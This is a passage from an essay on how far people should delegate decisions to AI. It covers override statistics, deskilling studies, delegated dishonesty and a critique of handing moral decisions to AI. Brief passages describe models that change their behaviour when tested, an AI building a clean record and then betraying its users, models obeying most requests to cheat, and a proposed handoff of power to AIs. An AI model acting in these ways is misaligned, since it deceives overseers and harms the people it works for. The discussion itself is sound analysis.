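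A test from her earlier work shows why these options aren't equal. Suppose Peter's mother can stay at home with paid carers or move to a flat near him, and after much thought neither seems better. If they were exactly equal, any small improvement to one would settle the matter. But when the flat turns out to include free parking, which makes it slightly better, she finds the choice just as hard.

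Chang argues that the difficulty of a hard choice isn't ignorance either. People choosing between two sealed boxes, with no way to find out more, could reasonably toss a coin. In a hard choice, nothing about the options themselves justifies tossing a coin, although people might have an outside reason to, such as being in a hurry.

According to her 2017 article "Hard Choices", people can instead commit to one option and so give themselves a new reason to choose it. Peter's mother might decide that she is someone who grows old among her neighbours. From then on, staying really is better for her, and she has reason to spend money on carers that she might have spent on the flat. People can also drift, by taking an option without committing to it.

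Chang's view implies that a machine can't commit to an option for anyone. An AI might predict perfectly which option Peter's mother would commit to, but she would still have to make the commitment herself. Similarly, a sister who knows that you will promise to visit hasn't made the promise for you.

Chang proposes designing machines to recognise hard choices so that people can step in, rather than banning machines from making decisions. She doubts that anyone could enforce such a ban, and points out that algorithms already decide who gets a mortgage and which news people read.

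Other philosophers explain hard choices without parity. John Broome argued in 1997 that these choices arise because "better than" is vague, like "bald". If he is right, a commitment settles a question that had no definite answer, without creating any value. Somebody would still have to settle it, and Peter's mother has a better claim to do so than a company's software, because she will live with the result.

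A harder objection is that people can commit to things they never chose, as couples in arranged marriages often do. So perhaps the AI could pick the flat and Peter's mother could commit to it afterwards. This is true, and it weakens the case for keeping machines away from hard choices altogether. But she could commit knowingly only if the AI told her the choice had been a hard one. If it just reported that the flat was best, she would assume the facts had settled it, and might never ask herself what kind of old age she wanted.

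### Who answers for the choice

*The Limits of Computation* quotes Weizenbaum, who wrote in 1972 that once no human is responsible for "what the machine says", there is no basis for challenging it. Suppose Peter's mother moves, hates it, and asks why. If Peter made the decision, he can give his reasons, listen to hers, apologise and try to put things right. An AI can also produce an explanation and an apology, but it has nothing to lose if it was wrong, and nobody can sensibly fine it or strike it off a register.

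*The Start Button Problem* explains that in traditional delegation, responsibility for a task passes to the delegate along with the power to do it. If Peter asks a nurse to give his mother her tablets and she agrees, the nurse is responsible for her own mistakes. An AI can take over the power, but it isn't clear that it can take over the responsibility, which may disappear unless people keep it. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* argues that responsibility disappears when people blame "the model" instead of those who chose its training data, decided what to reward and deployed it. The paper treats the ability to interrupt an AI as a moral requirement as well as a safety feature, drawing on the legend of the golem, a clay servant whose maker could deactivate it with a ritual.

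A person named as responsible for a decision also needs enough time and information to make it, and the power to refuse. Without these, she may become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system she couldn't really control, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people may be included in chains of AI agents to take the blame in this way. If Peter gets ten seconds to approve each change to his mother's medicines, his approval protects the company more than it protects her.

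People and organisations can be held responsible for decisions they didn't make. Dog owners answer for bites, and ministers answer for officials they have never met. A law could similarly make the company answer for its care software, and an insurer could pay for a broken hip. This argument therefore doesn't show that a human must make every important decision. The philosopher Patrick Lin told Conn that how much human control people need depends on the kind of decision. But responsibility does require that some person or organisation chose to give the machine its authority, knew roughly what that involved and could have done otherwise. The argument therefore supports having humans decide what to delegate, even where the machine makes every decision within the authority it is given.

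### What a sound transfer of authority requires

Tomašev and colleagues offer the most detailed account of how to delegate to AI safely, though nobody has yet tested their design as a whole. They first consider how easily anyone can check the result of a task, how easily anyone can undo it, and how far success is a matter of preference. An order for tablets is easy to check and undo, and its success depends little on preference. But when an 84-year-old moves out of her house, nobody will know for months whether the move has worked, the house may be gone by then, and success depends mostly on what she wants from her life.

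They recommend working out how to check a result before delegating the task. If nobody can check the result, the delegator should divide the task into smaller pieces until each piece can be checked. An agent should get only the permissions it needs, and for risky work only while it needs them. An agent that delegates to another should pass on fewer permissions than it has. If Peter's AI asks a taxi company's AI to arrange a ride to hospital for his mother, the second AI needs her address and the appointment time, but not her medical records.

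Peter can't reasonably inspect the fourth agent in a long chain, so each agent should be responsible for the agents it delegates to. At certain points, which the paper calls "liability firebreaks", an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human for new authority.

A good delegate also has to question orders. Management theorists call the instructions a subordinate carries out without thinking the "zone of indifference". If Peter, worried about a cold, tells the AI to cancel his mother's outings this week, it should ask whether he means the hospital appointment too. But if an AI asks about every instruction, people get used to approving whatever it asks, so Tomašev and colleagues want it to interrupt only when the stakes or the uncertainty are high.

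Dividing a task into pieces that people can check works much better for means than for goals. "Keep Mum well" might become meals eaten, tablets taken and steps walked, and she could do all three and still be miserable. The proposal partly allows for this by having a human specify the values and give repeated feedback where success is a matter of preference. It also notes that people would have to trust a fully autonomous agent with moral decisions, and that they may never choose to allow this.

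### Whether people can judge a better judge

The most serious objection to decide-to-delegate is that people may be unable to do it well. To delegate a decision sensibly, Peter has to judge whether the AI is good at making it. That takes some knowledge of the subject, and the further the AI surpasses him, the less of it he has. He would therefore be worst at deciding what to delegate when he had the most to gain from delegating. He could ask a second AI to assess the first, but then he would have to judge the second, and so on.

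Floridi and colleagues require the "decision about who should decide" to rest on knowledge of how the AI would act, which makes the difficulty more pressing. Susan Schneider told Conn that she didn't know how people could trust a system vastly smarter than they are, because the traditional ways of verifying its decisions no longer seem to work. Bruiger (2021), in *The Value Alignment Problem*, asks how people could evaluate the predictions of AIs that they can't understand.

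Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, which makes the regress less serious than it sounds. Anyone can confirm that a key opens a lock without knowing how to cut keys. A simple program can check every step of a formal proof that no human could have discovered. Where no such check exists, people can judge an expert in other ways without matching her expertise, as they already do with surgeons and accountants.

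One way is to look at the expert's track record. If an AI has handled *n* similar cases without a serious error, its true error rate is probably below about 3/*n*. This comes from solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives the highest error rate *p* that would still produce a clean record one time in twenty. A clean record over 300 cases is therefore consistent with an error rate of 1 percent, and ruling out a rate above one in a thousand takes about 3,000 cases. Peter will never see 3,000 cases, but a company or regulator could collect them from many families. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) similarly recommends basing trust mainly on evidence from outside the system rather than on the AI's stated confidence.

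The calculation assumes that future cases will resemble past ones and that the AI stays the same, but companies often update their models. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent can also improve its record by accepting only easy jobs, and they cite experiments in which AI models recognised that they were being tested and changed their behaviour. A very capable AI that meant to betray its users once, when it mattered most, would have a perfect record until then. A track record also requires an agreed way to judge results, and there isn't one for whether old people should have moved house, because nobody sees how the other choice would have turned out.

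Another way is to try the decision out while it can still be reversed. Peter's mother could spend a month in the flat before selling her house, and she wouldn't need to understand the AI's reasoning to know whether she was happy there. Alice's trading limit similarly caps what she can lose while she finds out how good her agent is.

Some decisions allow no trial, such as whether to have a major operation, and others take years to go wrong. A series of reversible steps can also add up to an irreversible change. If Peter's mother gives up her lunch club, then her car, then her garden, she could undo any one of these, but after two years she may no longer have a life at home to go back to.

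People can also set advisers against one another. A second AI could look for faults in the first one's plan, leaving Peter to judge particular criticisms instead of the whole subject. If three advisers each make the wrong recommendation 10 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority will be wrong only 2.8 percent of the time. But if all three learned from the same data and make the same mistakes, the majority will still be wrong 10 percent of the time. Tomašev and colleagues call heavy dependence on a few underlying models a "cognitive monoculture". Advisers far cleverer than Peter may also win arguments by being persuasive rather than right, and he might not be able to tell.

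Each of these methods works best for carrying out tasks and choosing means, where people can see the results and agree on what counts as success. Together they let people delegate a great deal to an AI whose work they couldn't do themselves. They work worst for decisions that happen once, can't be undone and depend on disputed values. People can make those decisions themselves and use AI only for advice. This leads to worse decisions if the AI would have chosen better, as supporters of handing over moral decisions believe. It also depends on people noticing which kind of decision they are facing, and experiments on how people rely on AI give some reason to doubt that they do.

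The regress doesn't favour merger, though, because a merged person would face it too. She would have to judge whether to trust the AI in her head, and the usual methods would work less well. She couldn't try brain surgery for a month and then go back to exactly how she was before. And if the AI's suggestions felt like her own ideas, as Tim Urban expected, she couldn't tell, as Peter can, which of her opinions came from the machine, so she wouldn't know when to ask for a second opinion.

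## How well people decide what to delegate

Peter can check his AI's record, try out its plans and ask for a second opinion, but only if he notices which decisions need that much care. Most of the evidence on whether people notice comes from experiments in which people see an AI's answer to a question, then accept it or give a different one. To override an AI is to reverse a decision it has made or recommended.

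### When teams of people and AI do worse than one partner

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Because the experiments scored performance in different ways, the researchers converted every difference into standard deviations, a measure known as Hedges' g.

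Teams of humans and AI outperformed people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations. But they scored 0.23 standard deviations below whichever partner was better alone, which puts the average team at about the 41st percentile of the better partner's results. A manager who cared only about scores would, on average, have done better to use that partner alone.

That average combines two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the team beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the team fell short of it by 0.54. One group of researchers got both results using the same interface and an equally accurate AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. In identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent.

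Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to distrust the AI. Humans made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems they examined, so someone who could hardly tell a fake review from a real one also had to judge whether the AI could. The problem raised by the regress objection therefore does occur, at least in a laboratory.

The results also depended on the type of task. Teams showed losses in performance when choosing between fixed options. They seemed to show gains when creating something, such as a text or an image, but this finding came from only 34 comparisons and could have been chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer had no detectable effect.

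Results varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular workplace. The analysis also left out tasks that a person or an AI cannot do alone, where teams would look best. Selective publication is a less likely explanation for the losses, because journals presumably prefer to publish successes.

Most of the AI in those experiments was an older kind that only classified things or made predictions. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text and images, this time using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026 it had collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, and teams beat people working alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the comparisons, from 54 experiments, included the AI's score by itself. In those, teams scored 0.35 lower than the person or the AI, whichever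 did better alone.

The shortfall looks bigger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, and excluding eight unusual experiments reduces it to 0.20. So there is no good evidence that teams have got worse. There is also no sign that more capable AI has solved the problem.

In a newer analysis, teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a job. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that had divided the work in advance, too few to tell whether doing so helped. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the new result as exploratory because they tested many features of the experiments, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

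*AutoAnalysis* used AI for nearly all of its reviewing, which is an obvious concern. An AI from a different company checked samples of 30 papers. It agreed with 90 percent of the decisions about which abstracts to keep and found no wrong figures, but the human checks were just as small. The analysis also covers only peer-reviewed papers, which take a long time to appear, so most of the models in it are probably well behind the best ones of late 2026. If current models are further ahead of the people working with them, the 2024 pattern suggests that people who overrule them will do more harm, as happened with human players on human-computer chess teams.

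### When an override helps

Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, and gets 90 right. A reviewer overrides 15 of its answers, correcting 5 mistakes but replacing 10 right answers with wrong ones. The final score is 90 + 5 − 10 = 85. She may think she has helped, because she caught half of the AI's errors, but her overrides made the results less accurate overall.

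When there are only two possible answers, every override either fixes an error or creates one, so overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right. If the reviewer overrides a share *o* of all cases, and a share *r* of her overrides are right, accuracy changes by *o* × (2*r* − 1). Here *o* is 0.15 and *r* is 1/3, so accuracy falls by 5 percentage points.

Overriding an AI improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are correct, which is hard to achieve when the AI is usually right. For example, an AI might get 90 of 100 scans right, while its reviewer would get 80 right by herself. Suppose her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, and she overrides it whenever she disagrees. She will be right in 8 of the 10 cases the AI gets wrong, and wrong in 18 of the 90 it gets right. Only 8 of her 26 overrides are correct, so the score falls from 90 to 80, the same as she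 would have scored without the AI.

Her overrides help only if she saves them for cases in which she is more reliable than the AI, which here means right more than 90 percent of the time. She might be that reliable when she has information the AI lacks, for example that the patient moved during the scan. The people judging hotel reviews evidently weren't so selective. Their team scored 69 against the AI's 73, so for every 100 reviews they made four more wrong overrides than right ones.

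The rule treats all errors as equally bad, and often they aren't. If the 5 corrections were tumours that the AI had missed, and the 10 new errors sent healthy people for a second scan, most patients would want the reviewer to keep overriding the AI. Overrides are also less risky when a question has more than two possible answers, because replacing one wrong answer with another does no extra damage. On such questions, overrides improve accuracy if corrections outnumber new errors.

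A reviewer's job gets harder as the AI improves. If the AI reads 99 of 100 scans correctly and the reviewer overrides 15 of its readings, those overrides can correct at most one mistake and will create at least 14.

### Why people pick the wrong cases

In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) found that people delegate badly for a reason other than a dislike of relying on machines. They asked 449 online workers to label 100 photographs, choosing from ten labels for each. Some of the workers could press a button to pass an image to an AI. These workers earned five cents for every correct answer, whether it was theirs or the AI's, so they had no financial reason to keep an image they couldn't identify.

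| Who labelled the images | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI that could delegate to people | 87.0% |
| Best possible division of the images | 89.9% |

People who could delegate to the AI showed no statistically significant improvement over people who couldn't, and they did worse than the AI alone. The AI delegated far better with a very simple rule, passing an image to a person whenever its confidence in its answer fell below 71.7 percent, the average human score. The researchers calculated this afterwards by pairing the AI with each of 146 people who had labelled every image. Only three pairs did worse than the AI alone.

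In a second experiment, 453 people also rated how certain they were about each image, from 1 to 4. They were quite willing to use the AI, and they sensibly delegated the images they felt least sure of. But for the hard images, which fewer than 70 percent of people labeled correctly, there was no detectable link between people's average certainty and how many of them were right.

The researchers then advised some of the participants to delegate every image they weren't certain about. These people delegated 34 percent instead of 13 percent, but their accuracy rose only from 74.8 to 76.7 percent, which may have been due to chance. When the software enforced the rule, accuracy reached 77.5 percent, hardly better than the AI alone. Some people may have claimed to be certain to keep an image for themselves. In a 2021 follow-up, participants saw the correct answer and the AI's answer after each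 image, but this had almost no effect on how much they delegated or how well they did.

In Fügener and colleagues' second experiment, people knew quite a lot about their own accuracy, but not enough to sort the hard images from one another. When they labelled an image themselves, they were right 87 percent of the time if they had felt certain and 43 percent if they had felt least certain. Fügener and colleagues therefore go a little too far in concluding that people lack metaknowledge, the ability to know what they know.

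A person whose answer is 87 percent likely to be right does better to keep it if the AI is right 77 percent of the time, but to delegate if the AI is right 90 percent of the time. So people may have to rely less on their own answers each time the AI improves, even though they feel just as certain as before and couldn't tell from the task itself that they need to.

The participants were online workers paid a few cents to name everyday objects and animals, with an AI that is now about ten years old. A radiologist with a career at stake might know her limits better, although Fügener and colleagues cite research in which training barely improved metaknowledge. The AI's success also depended on a realistic estimate of its own accuracy, which it put at about 77 percent, matching its actual result. To test this, the researchers blurred the images, which cut the AI's accuracy to 54 percent. Delegating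 to people could still raise accuracy by up to nine percentage points.

Fear of blame gives doctors another reason to accept an AI's answer. Allan Tucker of Brunel University, commenting in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), imagines a doctor who overrules the AI, turns out to be wrong and has to defend herself. Agreeing with the AI could seem safer to her, even when she has good grounds to object.

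### Colonoscopists who worked with AI

People are deskilled when they lose an ability because they let a machine do the work. Deskilling threatens the decide-to-delegate principle, because people who can no longer do a job will struggle to check the machine's work or take the job back.

The best-known evidence comes from doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The usual measure of their skill is the detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting growths in late 2021. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the system was introduced, the date of each colonoscopy determined whether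 the AI was switched on.

The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4 percent of 795 examinations to 22.4 percent of 648. The confidence interval for this six-point drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The drop persisted after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. More of the later patients were men, who tend to have more adenomas, which makes the drop more surprising.

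Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London doubts that the doctors, who averaged more than 27 years' experience, could have lost skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits. He also points out that the centres did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Poland had suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and those patients may have differed in ways the study didn't record.

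The detection rate in examinations with AI was 25.3 percent, which is also lower than the doctors' rate before AI was introduced, though that gap could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues think deskilling may have made AI look more useful in earlier trials than it was, because the doctors working without it had already got worse. But the lower rate with AI is a further reason for doubt, because something else that winter, such as the workload or the mix of patients, could have lowered detection with or without AI. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, which is mildly reassuring about the patients' health.

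In a letter responding to the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that "skill reallocation" describes the change better. When a tool reliably does part of a job, doctors practise that part less and pay more attention to the rest, such as making sure they have seen the whole lining of the bowel. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong, and they recommend regular sessions with it turned off. The study can't show whether the doctors improved at anything else. In reply, Budzyń and colleagues mentioned pilots whose manual flying had suffered from too much automation, but described their own study as a source of hypotheses for proper trials.

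### Programmers learning something new

People can also fail to learn a skill at all. This is easier to test, because researchers can randomly assign who gets the AI. Comparisons without random assignment can mislead. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes students who scored much higher on assignments, where they could use AI, than in supervised exams, where they couldn't. Assignments and exams also differ in format, timing and stakes, so nobody can tell how much of the gap is due to AI.

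In Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a set of Python programming tools that none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half had a chatbot that could write the whole solution on request. Afterwards everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, about three quarters of a standard deviation. The difference was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill people most need to supervise a machine that writes it. This is probably because the programmers without AI ran into more errors, typically three instead of one, and had to fix them. The AI also did not save a significant amount of time on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes working out what to ask it.

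People in the AI group used it in very different ways, which Shen and Tamkin identified by watching recordings of their screens:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix faults repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
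| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who copied the AI's code out by hand took longer than those who pasted it in, and learned no more. Trying to understand the code does seem to have helped. The two people with the best scores let the AI write the code, as the four fastest did, but then asked the AI questions about it. If this is right, people can delegate a task and still learn from it, though they won't save much time.

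The groups are tiny, however, and people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked about concepts may have been keener or better programmers to begin with. The random assignment supports only the overall comparison between having the AI and not having it, and that comparison covers just one hour with one unfamiliar tool, which the participants had no particular reason to remember. The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, complains that people are treating the paper as proof that AI makes you slower and dumber. It proves neither, because the experiment found no slowdown, and failing to learn Trio is different from losing a skill one already had.

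Shen and Tamkin expect worse results from newer coding agents, which need much less human involvement than the chatbot they used. That is plausible, but how much it would matter is less clear. A programmer who never has to use Trio again loses little by not learning it, but she loses more if her employer relies on her to catch the agent's mistakes.

### Letting a chatbot settle what to believe

Bowel examinations and programming tasks have right answers, but people also ask chatbots whether a partner is treating them badly or whether a suspicion is true. In doing so, they may hand over their own judgment as well as a task. Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations between members of the public and the company's chatbot, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025.

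The study looked for conversations that could disempower the user, for instance by seriously distorting her picture of reality. Severe cases were rare. The study estimates that they make up roughly one in 1,300 conversations, or about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. Signs that the user was severely vulnerable were more common, at about one conversation in 300, and tended to accompany the potential for disempowerment. Technical subjects such as software development accounted for about 40 percent of use and carried very little risk.

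The rate of one in 1,300 is per conversation, not per person. If the risk were spread evenly, someone who talked to Claude four times a day would have about one such conversation a year. More probably, a few people have many of them, and they are the least able to decide sensibly what to delegate.

The figures measure potential harm, and the study found actual signs of disempowerment less often. A transcript doesn't show what the user went on to believe or do. The study also covers only one week and one company's product, and that company did the analysis. It doesn't compare the results with what people would have done otherwise. Someone who lets Claude persuade her that her sister is plotting against her might have got the same idea from a friend or an internet forum.

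Still, the study is useful because it covers the kind of delegation that is hardest to notice. If Peter asks an AI who is right whenever he argues with his mother, he may end up letting it judge his family for him without having decided to.

### Delegating dishonesty

People sometimes delegate a task because they would rather not do it themselves. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) investigated this in 13 experiments. In the simplest, people watched ten die rolls and reported the results. They earned one cent for a reported 1, two for a 2 and so on, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves and others instructed a machine to do it.

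| How people made their reports | Honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Gave the machine an explicit rule for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose a set of example reports to train it on | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The less precisely people had to say what they wanted, the more they cheated. Someone who tells a machine to report a 6 whenever the die shows a 2 can't avoid seeing that she is lying. If she instead turns a dial towards profit, the machine works out the lie for her. The results were nearly the same in a second experiment with 801 people, in which delegating was optional and about half chose it.

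The researchers also had people write instructions in ordinary language, some for human agents and some for AI models. In the die game, people didn't ask machines to cheat significantly more than they asked humans to. In a more realistic game about declaring income for tax, with the tax going to the Red Cross, the difference was small. People wanted machines to declare 82.9 percent of their income and humans to declare 85.0 percent.

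The agents' responses differed much more. When people asked for outright cheating, human agents complied in only roughly 25 to 40 percent of cases, even though refusing cost them money. The AI models complied about 95 percent of the time in the die game and about 60 percent in the tax game. Replacing a human assistant who has a conscience with a compliant machine therefore removes some protection against a dishonest employer.

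The 15 percent is not a general estimate of how many people are honest when they use AI. The stakes were a few cents, and a dial with profit at one end encourages people to turn it that way, although changing the labels made little difference. The experiments used GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which have since been replaced by newer models. Current models may refuse more often, but this is uncertain because GPT-4 was easier to restrain than the newer models tested. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting the die rolls, added to the user's own instructions. General reminders about fairness and integrity were less effective, which is a problem because nobody can write a separate ban for every way of cheating.

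After participants had tried both ways, Köbis and colleagues also asked which they would prefer in future, and 74 percent said they would rather do the task themselves. Making that the default might prevent some of the cheating, and so might designs that require people to spell out what they want. Peter would find it harder to tell an AI to exaggerate his mother's symptoms to her insurer than to tell it to get the biggest payout it can.

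### Choosing cases and choosing rules

These experiments give a reviewer reason to doubt her instincts about when to overrule a machine. They don't show that people should stop deciding what to delegate, which is a separate decision based on different evidence. The reviewer sees one scan at a time and has to rely partly on how sure she feels, while a hospital deciding whether reviewers may override the AI at all can look at the results of the last thousand overrides.

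In the example of the scans, 5 of the reviewer's 15 overrides were right. That isn't enough for her to conclude that she is doing harm, because someone whose overrides were right half the time would do this badly by chance about 15 percent of the time. If the hospital pools 150 overrides and finds that 50 were right, bad luck is no longer a believable explanation. Even if nobody there reads scans better than the AI, the hospital can then decide to let the AI's answer stand in routine cases and allow overrides only when the reviewer has information that the AI lacks.

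Similarly, in the image experiments, the AI decided which photographs to pass on, but Fügener and colleagues wrote the rule it followed, using the scores of 149 people who had worked alone. So the best result in the experiment came from humans who had decided, on good evidence, to stop choosing case by case. They could also have withdrawn the rule if it had failed.

However, none of these experiments tests how well hospitals, companies or families choose such rules in practice. They may choose badly, since many organisations don't record how their overrides turn out and some will pick whatever is cheapest. Deskilling also makes a rule harder to reverse, so a hospital that wants to keep that option has to pay for doctors to practise without the AI, even in years when it doesn't need them to.

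Dishonesty is a danger as well as poor judgement. In a supplementary study by Köbis and colleagues, people chose an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier die rolls, and they preferred the dishonest ones, whether human or machine. Better statistics wouldn't have helped, because these people knew what they were delegating and to whom, and they chose the agent they wanted. This is a reason for laws and audits to limit what people may delegate, but it does little to justify leaving the choice to the machines, which carried out most of the requests to cheat.

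The experiments with scans, hotel reviews and die rolls all used questions that have a correct answer, so they can't show how often Peter would be right to overrule an AI about where his mother should live.

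## The case for handing moral decisions to AI

Some people expect AI to become better than humans at moral questions too, even though a question like where Peter's mother should live has no answer key. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that humans should then stop making most of the decisions that matter. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of the blogger Matthew Adelstein, who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research group that studies how to reach a very good future with AI. According to *AI Moral Enhancement*, the philosopher Eric Dietrich made a more extreme argument earlier, that humans should choose extinction and leave the planet to morally superior machines.

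A handoff means passing most high-stakes decisions, moral ones included, from humans to AI. Bentham's Bulldog wants to hand off only to AIs that weigh moral arguments and sometimes change their values as a result. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI could surpass humans in virtue, competence and speed.
2. Past societies committed moral catastrophes, and ours probably does too.
3. Most of the value of the future depends on hard moral questions. Humans are unlikely to answer them correctly, or to act on the answers if AI supplied them.
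4. Human values will change enormously over time unless somebody locks them in, which would be worse.
5. Most future minds may be digital, so a future run by humans could leave nearly everyone without a say.
6. Humans should therefore hand off once AIs meet certain conditions.

He compares three futures. The correct values guide everything in the best one, a compromise among reasonable moral views does in the second, and no moral view guides the world in the third, much as now. He guesses that each is worth less than a tenth of the one before, so the third would have less than 1 percent of the value of the best.

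Population ethics shows how a moral mistake could do so much harm. According to totalism, the best population is the one with the most total wellbeing. According to critical-level theories, an extra life is an improvement only if its wellbeing exceeds some level. Suppose one plan creates 1,000 people with a wellbeing of 1 each, and another creates 10 people with 80 each. Under totalism, the first plan is better, by 1,000 to 800. If the critical level is 5, each life counts for its wellbeing minus 5, so the first plan scores −4,000 and the second 750. A civilisation that filled galaxies according to the wrong theory could make things worse than if it had left them empty.

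### The conditions and the compromise

Bentham's Bulldog sets six conditions for a handoff:

| Condition | What he wants to see first |
|---|---|
| Alignment | Strong evidence, from behaviour or from inspecting the AIs' inner workings, that they aren't scheming |
| Philosophical aptitude | A real interest in moral truth, and more skill than the best human philosophers |
| No lock-in | Willingness to change their values in response to new evidence |
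| Coherence | Stable preferences that change only for good reasons |
| Intelligence | Immense superiority to humans before most decisions pass to AI |
| Testing | Good low-stakes decisions, such as running a company, then a period when people make high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with AI |

He doesn't think current AIs are coherent enough, although he suspects he would generally prefer Claude's decisions to those of most presidents. A handoff could happen gradually, for example if countries let digital minds vote and these minds came to outnumber people.

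He also proposes a compromise in which humans would keep the solar system and a large share of resources, and AIs would decide what to do with the rest of the universe. Most people care far more about what happens near Earth than about distant galaxies, so each side would get most of what it wanted.

This resembles the nature reserve that Musk expects, except that it is enormous and its residents have agreed to live there. The agreement would be hard to enforce, because AIs with billions of other stars would soon be far more powerful than anyone in the solar system, and people whose labour nobody needed would have little to bargain with. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* argues for making some deals early, while nobody knows who will be strong, because such deals tend to reflect mutual benefit rather than bargaining power. That might produce fairer terms, but humans would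 still depend on the AIs to honour them.

### Virtue, competence and speed

Bentham's Bulldog sees no obvious limit to how compassionate or honest AI could be, because engineers can build it with moral aims in mind, whereas evolution shaped people to reproduce. The Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold argue that AI must be morally better than us to be safe, because people treat one another and other animals so badly that a superintelligence with human morals would be dangerous.

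These are good reasons to think that very virtuous AI is possible. Bentham's Bulldog also claims that AIs are already nicer, friendlier and more reflective than people, which is harder to establish. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which people rated models' moral advice at least as highly as that of professional ethicists. But it also cites evidence that models make judgements about particular cases that don't match the principles they endorse, and adapt their justifications to whoever seems to be asking. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) tested 13 models and found that some gave lofty justifications that their choices didn't match. It proposes the term "moral ventriloquism" for moral language that may have no matching reasoning behind it.

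People are hypocrites too, so this doesn't show that AI is worse. But a person who gives wise answers about moral problems usually understands them, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns against assuming the same of a language model. Most of the machines in Köbis and colleagues' experiments would probably have answered sensibly if asked whether lying is wrong, but they carried out most requests to cheat.

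On competence, Bentham's Bulldog points out that giving an amateur a veto over Magnus Carlsen's moves would not improve his chess. This is a good argument for letting AI choose the means when people agree on the goal. It works less well for the village school, where residents disagree about the goal.

Speed matters in emergencies, when people may not have time to approve each decision. But they can authorise fast responses in advance, as they do with airbags. Most of the value in Bentham's Bulldog's argument comes from far less urgent decisions, such as which lives to create in other galaxies.

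### Past catastrophes and future minds

His historical premise is much harder to reject. Nearly every past society accepted some combination of slavery, torture, unnecessary war and systematic discrimination, so it would be surprising if ours were the first to avoid serious moral error. He suggests, for example, that we may be wrong to ignore the suffering of wild animals, which most people have never considered.

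But AI learns its morals largely from the same people. The training data for a language model built from the books of 1750 would have included many respectable defences of slavery and some objections to it. A very good reasoner might have seen that the objections were right, and the case for handing moral decisions to AI depends on whether the model would have done so.

Bentham's Bulldog supports the premise about digital minds with an estimate from Bostrom that there could be a quadrillion times as many digital minds as humans. He argues that even if computers probably can't be conscious, the expected number of digital minds is so large that their interests outweigh the harm of taking decisions away from humans.

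However, whoever creates these minds can choose what they are like. A reader commenting on Forethought's website objected that powerful people would produce digital minds to vote for them. A party ten million votes short could copy a loyal supporter ten million times. Bentham's Bulldog replied that AIs controlled by corporations or states presumably wouldn't be virtuous, and he supports a handoff only to virtuous AIs. The reader answered that owners could make their AIs virtuous, then alter them once they had the vote.

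A being can also have rights without governing. Children can't vote, but the law protects them from cruelty. Humans could protect digital minds in the same way and limit how many anyone may create. Our treatment of farm animals gives some reason to doubt that we would. The premise therefore supports strong legal protection for digital minds much better than giving them most of the power.

### Who certifies a moral expert

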